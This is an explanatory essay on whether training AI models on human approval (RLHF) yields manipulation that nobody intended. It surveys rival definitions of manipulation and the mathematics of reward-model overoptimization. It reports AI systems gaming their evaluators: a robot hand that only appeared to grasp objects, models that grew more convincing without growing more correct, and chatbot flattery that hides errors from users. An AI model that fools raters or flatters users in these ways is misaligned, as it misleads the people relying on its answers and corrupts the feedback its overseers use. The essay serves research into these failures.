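# Whether optimizing against human approval produces manipulation that nobody intended

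## Training on human approval and the claim about manipulation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. The method suits tasks where a person can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule for one, which includes much of what people ask of a chatbot. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

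Developers use approval as a proxy for quality, such as a correct answer or sound advice. Training rewards whatever the evaluator scores highly, whether the evaluator is a person or a model trained to imitate people's ratings. An answer can score highly because it is correct, but also because it sounds correct, flatters the reader, or omits what the reader would have objected to. A number of AI researchers have argued that strong optimization for approval will produce answers that score highly for these other reasons, and that some of these answers will manipulate the people judging them, although neither the developer nor the model set out to manipulate anyone.

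### How the training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes the basic procedure in three steps. The procedure starts with a language model that does little besides continue text. In one of the book's examples, such a model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds like an assistant.

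Next, people judge its answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single number. The usual formula, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

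P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula doesn't account for why people chose as they did. If raters tend to favour long answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but if most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as a preference.

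In the last step the assistant model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, because it assigns a probability to each possible output. The policy produces a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers subtract a penalty from each score:

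score = r(output) − λ · log(π(output) / π₀(output))

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives the output, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gave some answer one time in a thousand and the policy now gives it one time in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so with λ at 0.1 the answer loses about 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

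The InstructGPT team added this penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026. Without a restraint like this, policies can produce repeated text, strings of special characters or sudden switches of language. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model, but it doesn't measure honesty. If the starting model already gave a misleading answer fairly often, the policy can give it even more often with little added penalty.

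RLHF is now one of several training stages. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores the model on tasks whose results a developer can check, such as mathematics problems, so the score does not depend on human approval. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly handles the style of answers and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons, but they still optimize for human approval.

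Developers can also select for approval without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a convincing falsehood that the reward model scores above all the others. With a single sample, the user sees such an answer 1% of the time. With a hundred samples, the user sees one about 63% of the time, even though the model's parameters have not changed. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. Both methods are forms of selection, meaning any process that makes highly scored outputs more likely.

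### Annotators and users

Whose approval the developer collects matters a good deal. Feedback can come from annotators, who are paid to judge outputs, or from the users talking to the model, who give it through a thumbs-up button or their behaviour.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why developers find user feedback attractive. It costs them nothing, satisfied users come back, and it allows a model to adapt to each person. The last of these is also where the danger lies. A policy generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick pays only if it works on average across the whole pool of annotators. Users reveal themselves in conversation. A policy can therefore come to treat a trusting user differently from a sceptical one, if the two reward different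 things. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as in some data collection, give away the same kind of information.)

Users have more reason than annotators to care whether advice is good, because they have to live with the consequences, but they usually rate it before they see those consequences.

### Goodhart's law and the first warnings

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. Human approval may track quality well among ordinary answers but poorly among answers selected for high approval.

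Early RLHF experiments already produced unintended behavior. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. In the main experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. But when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy moved into situations that the reward model had learned little about. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

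That remedy depends on people being able to see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the same work, describes a case, not included in the paper, where they could not. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Presumably, raters preferred these clips because a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it on flat video, so the reward model learned to score such clips highly and the policy moved towards producing them. More comparisons of the same kind would have strengthened the habit. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge.

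The robot hand is anecdotal evidence. OpenAI published an animation and a few sentences, with no figures on how often the behaviour arose. The case is useful because the policy needed so little to produce the behaviour. In the method that Christiano and colleagues describe, a policy receives observations of its environment and outputs actions, but it does not observe the raters.

Christiano extended the worry from robots to society in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice, he wrote, can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Trial and error is not an option for someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning greatly strengthens trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to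 measure and goals that are not. Christiano expected that optimizing for easily measured proxies would stop serving the goals they stood for. For instance, a police force optimized for low complaints and a reported sense of security would end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security.

He granted that people would manage for a while by noticing such failures and improving the measures, as OpenAI did with its white lines. He was pessimistic because he also assumed that the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to repair by their own reasoning, so repairs would also have to come from trial and error against some easily measured goal. This assumption is the most open to doubt, and the essay supports it with scenarios but no experiments.

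The second half of the essay describes a different danger, that training might produce policies that seek influence for themselves and perform well because good performance brings them influence. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often this would happen, and that there is no clear line between it and the failure of a proxy. Still, such a policy has a purpose of its own, which persuasion learned by trial and error does not require.

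### Three assertions in one claim

The claim that optimizing for approval produces unintended manipulation combines three assertions:

- Selection for approval finds outputs with high approval and low true quality.
- Some of these outputs win approval by influencing the evaluator, that is, by changing the evaluator's beliefs, feelings, preferences or situation.
- None of this requires intent.

The claim about selection can be true even if the claim about influence is false. The Pong volleys scored well with a reward model trained on too little data, and a person watching them would presumably have rated them lower. The robot hand did fool people, but through a weakness they already had, since anyone can misjudge depth on a flat screen. Neither case shows a policy influencing someone's feelings or preferences. An answer can also influence its reader and still be good. A nervous speaker who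 reads a warm and accurate reply the night before a presentation may feel calmer and rate it higher. A study therefore needs separate evidence to show that low-quality outputs get high ratings and that outputs influence the people rating them.

Manipulation could likewise require intent even if the other two assertions hold, because effective manipulation may be so hard to find by chance that only a model that represents its reader and plans around them produces it. Best-of-N sampling gives some reason to doubt this. When a reward model picks the most convincing of a hundred answers, the user can get a more misleading answer even though the selection gives no new purpose to the model that wrote the answers. But this happens only if a convincing falsehood is among the hundred, and how often one is depends on the model and the task.

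All three assertions go beyond the weaker claim that an incentive exists. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase the reward it receives in training. They point out that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on another behaviour that is good enough. Much of the disagreement in the field is about this gap between incentive and behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reject that experiment's setup but call it "clearly true" that optimizing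 for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They doubt that the experiment shows whether, or how far, standard training on annotator feedback leads models to act on those incentives.

### Where intent could lie

The word "unintended" is ambiguous in this literature. Wen and colleagues use it to mean that the developers did not intend the behavior, which leaves open what, if anything, the model intends.

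A developer who trains a sales assistant to close sales by whatever works intends to influence customers, while one who trains on thumbs-up ratings, believing they reflect good answers, does not intend to mislead anyone. A developer who knows the risk of misleading people and carries on falls between these cases, and definitions of manipulation differ on whether such recklessness is enough to count.

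The trained model is the other possible source of intent. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. By this definition, a chatbot would have intent if it worked out which argument a particular reader would fall for and used it for that reason, but not if it merely wrote in a confident tone because confident answers scored well in training. Both may produce the same sentence, so the output alone may not show whether the chatbot had intent.

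Training makes misleading answers common because they win approval, but this does not show that the training process intends to mislead. Carroll and colleagues cite a rough definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Training comes close to meeting it, since it would have produced a curt model if the raters had liked curt answers. But they also cite an account of intent, modelled on criminal law, which requires a system to foresee that its action will cause the result. Training involves very little foresight. It scores the answers the policy has produced and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If that counted as intent, natural selection would intend a moth's camouflage. The reward model does predict approval, but its prediction is a single number, the same whether an answer would inform the rater or deceive them.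 The calculation does not represent the rater's false belief, so training cannot aim at producing one.

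## Definitions of manipulation with and without intent

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and biologists and legislators have their own definitions. If it does require intent, "unintended manipulation" is a contradiction, and training a chatbot on human approval does not by itself make it a manipulator. A model that learned to flatter only because raters liked flattery would be doing something else, perhaps something just as bad.

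Ordinary usage does not settle how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in 2026) starts from tactics that people commonly call manipulative, such as guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgment. Some of these tactics involve deception, while others are done openly. None of them is rational persuasion or coercion, but the same is true of dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulation.

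### Intent to trick and intent to hide

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant to the situation, a desire should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to move the levers away from these settings. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) defines this account precisely: an agent manipulates someone if and only if the agent intentionally influences that person's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what the agent considers ideal for that person.

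Noggle used the influencer's own standard for matters such as whether a slight deserves anger or mere annoyance. He doubted that an objective standard exists for such matters, and he rejected the recipient's standard because influencers often don't know it and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's standard makes manipulation resemble lying, since lying means saying what one believes to be false.

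Werner illustrates an odd consequence of this choice with an invented character called Egon. Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires, and he sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. He deceives them and plays on their emotions, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers their ideal, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates. Such a person is far-fetched, but a model trained on approval could more plausibly resemble him. If the model had aims, and training had given it no standard for its readers except that they approve, it would be in Egon's position, and the trickery account would fail to count it as manipulative even though it had intentions.

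Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, as quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This separates manipulation from coercion, where the victim has to know about the threat, such as a robber's gun.

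People can recognize an influence and still be swayed by it. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation is hidden by definition, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it, which shifts the burden of preventing it onto the target. Under that definition, a chatbot company could end its manipulation by displaying a notice that the chatbot tends to flatter, even if users still believed the flattery.

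The account also leaves open what must be hidden. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that it could be the outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. On the last reading, any AI-written text that is not labelled as such would count as hidden influence. In approval training, even the developer may not know which features of a reply led raters to approve it, so the influence can be hidden even though nobody hid it. Such influence meets the requirement of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that manipulation be hidden, but not their requirement that it be intentional.

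### An aim with recklessness about the means

Marcia Baron, another philosopher, holds that a manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "A combination of intent and recklessness" is enough, meaning that the manipulator aims to get the other person to do something and is reckless about how. In Baron's view, the manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. Kate Manne uses the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne argues that Joan manipulates them even though she does not consciously intend this effect.

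Baron's view fits some cases of approval training well. A company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings usually wants people to be pleased and to come back. If it knows that flattery pleases them and doesn't check which kinds of replies get high ratings, it has an aim and is reckless about the means, which is enough for manipulation on Baron's view. A company with no reason to suspect a problem is not reckless, so the same reply from the same model could be manipulation or an accident, depending on what the company knew at the time. Companies have had a harder time claiming ignorance since researchers began publishing warnings like Christiano's.

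Baron's definition still requires someone to have the aim. It can cover a reckless developer, but it does not cover a system that learned a manipulative technique in training even though its developer took reasonable care.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft, thinks manipulation should be defined by what manipulators fail to care about. His original definition has two conditions. The manipulator uses some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they may have to do, think or feel it. For example, a salesperson may use flattery to sell someone a car that suits them. The buyer has good reasons to buy the car, but the flattery reveals none of them, and the salesperson doesn't care whether it does.

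On this view, a manipulator can even use good arguments. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who cares nothing about the environment and gives sound arguments for protecting it only because voters happen to respond to sound arguments. Nobody ends up with a faulty belief, so the trickery account does not easily explain why she is manipulative. Not everyone will agree that she is, since voters who hear sound arguments for a true conclusion have arguably got what they needed, whatever the speaker's motives.

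The original definition still requires an aim, which Klenk's later work replaces with a function. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The awkward cancellation page has the function of locking customers in, and this function explains the page's design even if no individual intended it. Elsewhere Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps the version that sells most. The site's owner may want only an effective page, and may never learn that the winning version works by misleading people. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) describes such influence as non-accidental but not intentional.

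A/B testing is selection in much the same sense as best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, so the functional version applies directly to models trained on approval. RLHF had shaped ChatGPT from the start, so Klenk's 2024 article on generative AI was already out of date in treating this as a matter for the future and saying that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to any goal other than predicting text.

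The functional version may apply too widely. RLHF selects every kind of reply for approval, including correct proofs. If the function of the whole process is to win approval, then nothing the model writes has the function of revealing reasons, and all of it counts as manipulation. On a more careful reading, whether a feature of a reply is manipulative depends on why it scored well. A clear explanation may have scored well because raters followed the reasoning, and a compliment because it pleased them. The definition then distinguishes the two, but applying it requires knowing why the raters approved, which a reward model's score does not record. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI as manipulative "remains a key challenge".

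### The case of Daniel

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson leave intention out of their definition of manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), their short version of a longer paper, *Manipulative Machines*, describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users extremist propaganda together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers enjoy the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. It seems natural to say that these users have been manipulated, even though no person intended it.

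Defining manipulation as any influence on people's beliefs, desires or emotions that bypasses their rational decision-making would capture the case, but it is far too broad. Pepp and her co-authors show this with a second example. Daniel has been sober for three months, after leaving a relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has plainly not manipulated him.

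They reply by adding a condition about origins. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence people by bypassing their reason and is present partly because of that tendency. The propaganda meets this condition, since it is on the screen partly because it keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose. The stranger's face doesn't meet it, because Daniel's reaction to the face plays no part in explaining why it looks the way it does.

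The added condition also helps with a problem that Carroll and colleagues raise for any definition without intent. During training, a system sometimes tries out behaviours at random, and one of these might be covert, harmful and something the training setup would reward. Calling this manipulation seems too harsh, since the system found the behaviour by accident. On the view of Pepp and her co-authors, the first flattering falsehood that a policy produces by chance is no more manipulative than the stranger's face. If the falsehood scores well and training makes it common, later instances do count as manipulation, because they occur as a result of its effect on people.

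Pepp's definition treats the same text differently depending on how the model learned to produce it, even though a reader would see no difference. Carroll and colleagues note that language models can also learn manipulative writing by imitating their training data, which includes novels full of it. A guilt trip that a chatbot copies from a novel appears because such passages are common in the data, whereas the same guilt trip after RLHF may appear because it worked on raters.

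Even with this condition, the definition has some odd results. Babies' faces plausibly look as they do partly because such faces make adults want to care for them, and this response involves little reasoning, so by the definition a baby's face manipulates its parents. Defenders could accept this or add that manipulation must work against the person's interests or better judgment. Either answer is tolerable. The case is very different from chatbots, but it shows that the definition leaves out part of the word's ordinary meaning, since calling something manipulation usually implies wrongdoing.

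The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the view of Pepp and her co-authors among those that hold that true manipulation requires intent and that technology manipulates only "in a looser sense". But in their Cardiff University article, they insist that their claim about algorithms is literal and precise.

### Deception without a mind in biology

Biologists have used definitions of this kind for decades because they study animals and plants that mislead others without having thoughts about them. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer the courtship flashes of males of another genus by imitating the reply of that genus's females, then eat the males that come close. Some orchids resemble female insects closely enough that males try to mate with the flowers, picking up pollen as they do.

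William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), define deception in a way that includes such cases and does not depend on what the signaller believes or wants. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response would be appropriate if what the signal normally indicates were true, but in this instance it is not. A male firefly that approaches a flashing *Photuris* female is deceived in this sense, because his approach benefits her and would be appropriate if the flash came from a female of his own species.

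In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. The second condition, like the condition about origins in the reply to the Daniel case, excludes incidental effects, such as a mouse's rustling attracting an owl.

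These biological definitions need some adapting before they apply to a chatbot. A firefly benefits by eating and reproducing, and the nearest equivalent for a way of replying is becoming more common through training. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, and it explains how misleading replies can spread without anyone intending to deceive. However, it does not assign blame, since nobody holds an orchid responsible for misleading an insect. People who call a chatbot manipulative usually do mean to hold someone responsible, and a biological definition is not enough for that.

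### Definitions written for AI systems

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls an AI-generated statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those of a person with the relevant information and time to think. He calls it manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Neither definition depends on the intentions behind the statement or on its history. Tarsney intends this as a stricter standard than people normally apply to one another. It doesn't cover Daniel's stranger, who made no statement to him, but it does cover honest mistakes, so a chatbot that gives the wrong departure time for a train deceives its user. That is far from the ordinary meaning of "deceive", but it may suit a standard meant to protect readers,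 because the user misses the train whether or not the error was intended.

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind also define manipulation without reference to intent. A system manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the system and at least one of three things brought it about: the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person faced some cost for not complying. Benefit is measured by the system's training objective, so the system doesn't need to want anything. Kenton and colleagues chose a broad definition for safety and acknowledged that it might be too broad. Carroll and colleagues note that it could wrongly label a story as manipulative because it plays on its reader's emotions.

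Carroll and colleagues describe four properties, or "axes", that people use to define manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a definition of their own, and none of the four properties is straightforward.

Carroll and colleagues expect incentives in training to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. An incentive alone is not enough for manipulation, however. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random parameters could produce a manipulative sentence by chance.

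Definitions of manipulation that leave out intent can count accidents as manipulation. Requiring intent would exclude accidents, but researchers have not agreed how to measure intent in an AI system.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But someone can know what the advertisements on a web page are doing, and not accept it, without being coerced, because she can close the page at any time.

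To judge whether an influence harmed someone, we need to know how they would have fared without it. People change anyway, often for the better, so comparing them with their earlier selves is not enough. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how someone's preferences would have shifted without the system. For a news feed, "without the system" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the choice depends partly on values. Others avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition also covers software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster.

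### The European prohibition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion need not be the objective, but the prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

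The phrase "or the effect" removes the need to prove that anyone wanted the distortion, but "purposefully", which describes the technique, still seems to require some purpose. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission favours the wider reading, under which the prohibition can cover a system that manipulates people even if neither its provider nor the company using it intended this. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the wording means. For ordinary chatbot flattery, the threshold of significant harm is likely to matter more than intent, because most flattering replies do not come close to causing such harm.

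### One reply under every definition

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her plan for a bakery is sound, and the plan counts the income from one contract twice. The chatbot replies that her figures are solid and that she has a rare talent for business. The company that trained the chatbot meant to reward good advice and had no reason to suspect a problem. The reply became likely only because the company's raters liked praise and did not check sums. Suppose also that the chatbot neither predicts what the woman will believe nor plans around such a prediction.

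| Definition | What it requires | Does the reply count as manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle's trickery account | An intention to move someone's attitudes away from what the influencer considers ideal | No, because neither the company nor the model has this intention |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler, Nissenbaum) | Intentional influence of which the person is unaware | No, because the influence is hidden but nobody intended it |
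| Baron's view | An aim to get someone to do something, with recklessness about the means | No, but yes if the company had wanted approval and ignored a known risk |
| Indifference view, original version | An aim, with disregard for whether the method reveals reasons | No, because the company meant to reward good advice |
| Indifference view, functional version | A function of influencing people that is not explained by revealing reasons | Yes, because the praise scored well by pleasing raters |
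| Intention-free view of Pepp and co-authors | Influence that bypasses reason and is present partly because it does so | Yes, if the praise swayed raters without their weighing the plan |
| Biological deception (Searcy, Nowicki) | A false signal that draws a response benefiting the signaller | Deceptive, if becoming more common counts as a benefit |
| Tarsney's standard | A statement that leads people away from what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions | Deceptive at once, and manipulative if she invests because of it |
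| Kenton and colleagues' definition | A response that benefits the system, through bypassed reason, a faulty mental state or pressure | Yes towards the raters; towards the woman only if her reaction feeds back into training |
| The four axes | No single requirement | Incentive present, intent absent, covertness likely, harm if she acts on it |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts behaviour and does or is likely to do significant harm | Probably not for the reply alone; possibly if such replies regularly led to large losses |

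The definitions divide mostly over intent. The entry for Kenton and colleagues shows a further complication, because the raters produced the reward but the woman is harmed. Her reaction may not benefit the system, so on a strict reading the reply manipulated the raters, whom it did not harm, and only misled her. The view of Pepp and her co-authors handles this better, because it depends only on whether the reply was given because such replies tend to sway people, and praise presumably sways bakers and raters in much the same way.

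If the raters had approved only because the double counting was hard to spot, and not because of the praise, the answer under that view would be less certain. A rater who reasons carefully from too little information has made a mistake, but it's hard to say that anything bypassed their reason. The reply would still be deceptive by Tarsney's standard.

### What depends on the definition

Blame depends heavily on whether manipulation requires intent. Noggle's account requires a person or system with the relevant intention, while Baron's also covers people who were reckless. Pepp and her co-authors name the algorithm itself as the manipulator, but conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing potential manipulators into the world. Carroll and colleagues likewise hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, whether or not the systems have intent. A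 company can be at fault for failing to check what behavior it was rewarding, just as a manufacturer can be at fault for a defect that nobody wanted.

Whether a definition requires intent also determines what a prohibition covers. According to Carroll and colleagues, financial regulation requires intent for market manipulation in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A rule that requires intent gives companies a reason not to investigate what their training rewards, because that knowledge would incriminate them. A rule that doesn't require intent avoids this problem, but without some other limit, such as the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, it will cover emotional stories and helpful teaching software.

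The choice of definition affects detection most, because each definition calls for different evidence. Under an intent-based definition, researchers have to find out whether a model plans around its reader's beliefs, which requires formal tests or examining its internal workings. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, researchers could ask users whether they noticed any influence, although Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself may prompt people to say yes. For the functional definitions, researchers can compare how often a model gives flattering falsehoods before and after training on approval, and test whether raters prefer those falsehoods because of the flattery. Tarsney's standard requires comparing what readers believe after the reply with what they would believe if they had the facts.

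A filter that searches replies for manipulative wording will miss some cases and flag harmless ones. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a manipulative guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

The harm to a person does not depend on how researchers define manipulation. If a woman signs a lease because of a chatbot's reply, she owes the same rent whether the model planned to deceive her, training favoured flattery, or the reply was a random error. The total harm depends partly on how many people receive such replies, which researchers can measure without agreeing on what to call them.

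## What theory says strong selection finds against a fixed evaluator

How many people receive misleading replies depends partly on what selection for approval does with an evaluator's mistakes. Some of this is simple mathematics. Suppose the evaluator's judgment never changes, and write the approval that an answer gets as a sum:

approval = true quality + error

The evaluator's error is positive when an answer sounds better than it is and negative when a good answer reads badly. These errors may well average zero over all the answers a model gives, but they won't over the answers with the highest approval, because a large positive error is one way for an answer to get high approval. Selecting for approval therefore partly selects for answers the evaluator overrates.

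Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split for a simple case. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of an answer's lead in score comes from quality and half from error. Measured in standard deviations, the best-scoring of 100 answers is then on average about 1.8 units better than a typical answer, and overrated by another 1.8. For the best of 10,000, both figures are about 2.7.

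So in this case the user gets better answers. They are not as good as their scores suggest, but stronger selection never makes them worse. Quality can fall only if the errors are of a different kind.

### Rare errors of enormous size

One possibility is that a few errors are enormous. Statisticians call a quantity heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but height is not. If two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it, whereas if their combined height is four metres, both are probably tall.

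Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this reasoning to approval in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an answer with an extremely high score almost certainly got it through one very large error, and its quality is probably ordinary. They prove that if error and quality are also independent, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the starting model's average as the threshold rises.

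The KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers once in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 also gains about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Neither policy improves quality. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points through error alone would take a KL divergence above 110.

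Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no ceiling, it grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers answers whose quality has a ceiling, such as those that are either right or wrong. With normal errors, the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N sampling keeps rising towards the ceiling. With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the ceiling, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average.

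Kwa and colleagues also tested two real reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, and the test covered only two models. But ratings from a thumbs-up button or a five-star scale are bounded, so heavy tails are probably not the main danger in training on human approval.

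### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it, and they describe a case where the violation matters even though errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose an evaluator rates very good and very bad answers exactly right but middling ones erratically. The highest scores then go to middling answers, and even the strongest selection will keep choosing them.

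The result is worse if the evaluator's errors vary most on bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can then do worse than random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed. In an invented example, good answers have a quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad answers have a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. A good answer has a 50% chance of scoring above 1, and a bad answer has a 31% chance. Each has a 16% chance of scoring above 2, but a bad answer is about 4,700 times as likely as a good one to score above 6. Mild selection therefore improves quality, but strong selection eventually makes it worse than random choice would.

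Human raters could plausibly be like this. Wrong answers to a hard question range from ones any rater would catch to ones hardly any would, so approval may vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. The size of that difference surely depends on the subject and the rater, and the theorem doesn't specify it.

### Measurements of overoptimization

To measure how quality changes, researchers need a scale for the strength of selection, and most use KL divergence. For best-of-N they can calculate it exactly. Consider an answer that outscores a fraction u of the answers the model might give. Picking the best of N makes that answer N·u^(N−1) times as likely, because the other N−1 samples all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers picked gives

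KL = log N − (N−1)/N

which is about 3.6 for N = 100 and 10 for N = 60,000. Because of the logarithm, even a huge number of samples doesn't take best-of-N far from the starting model.

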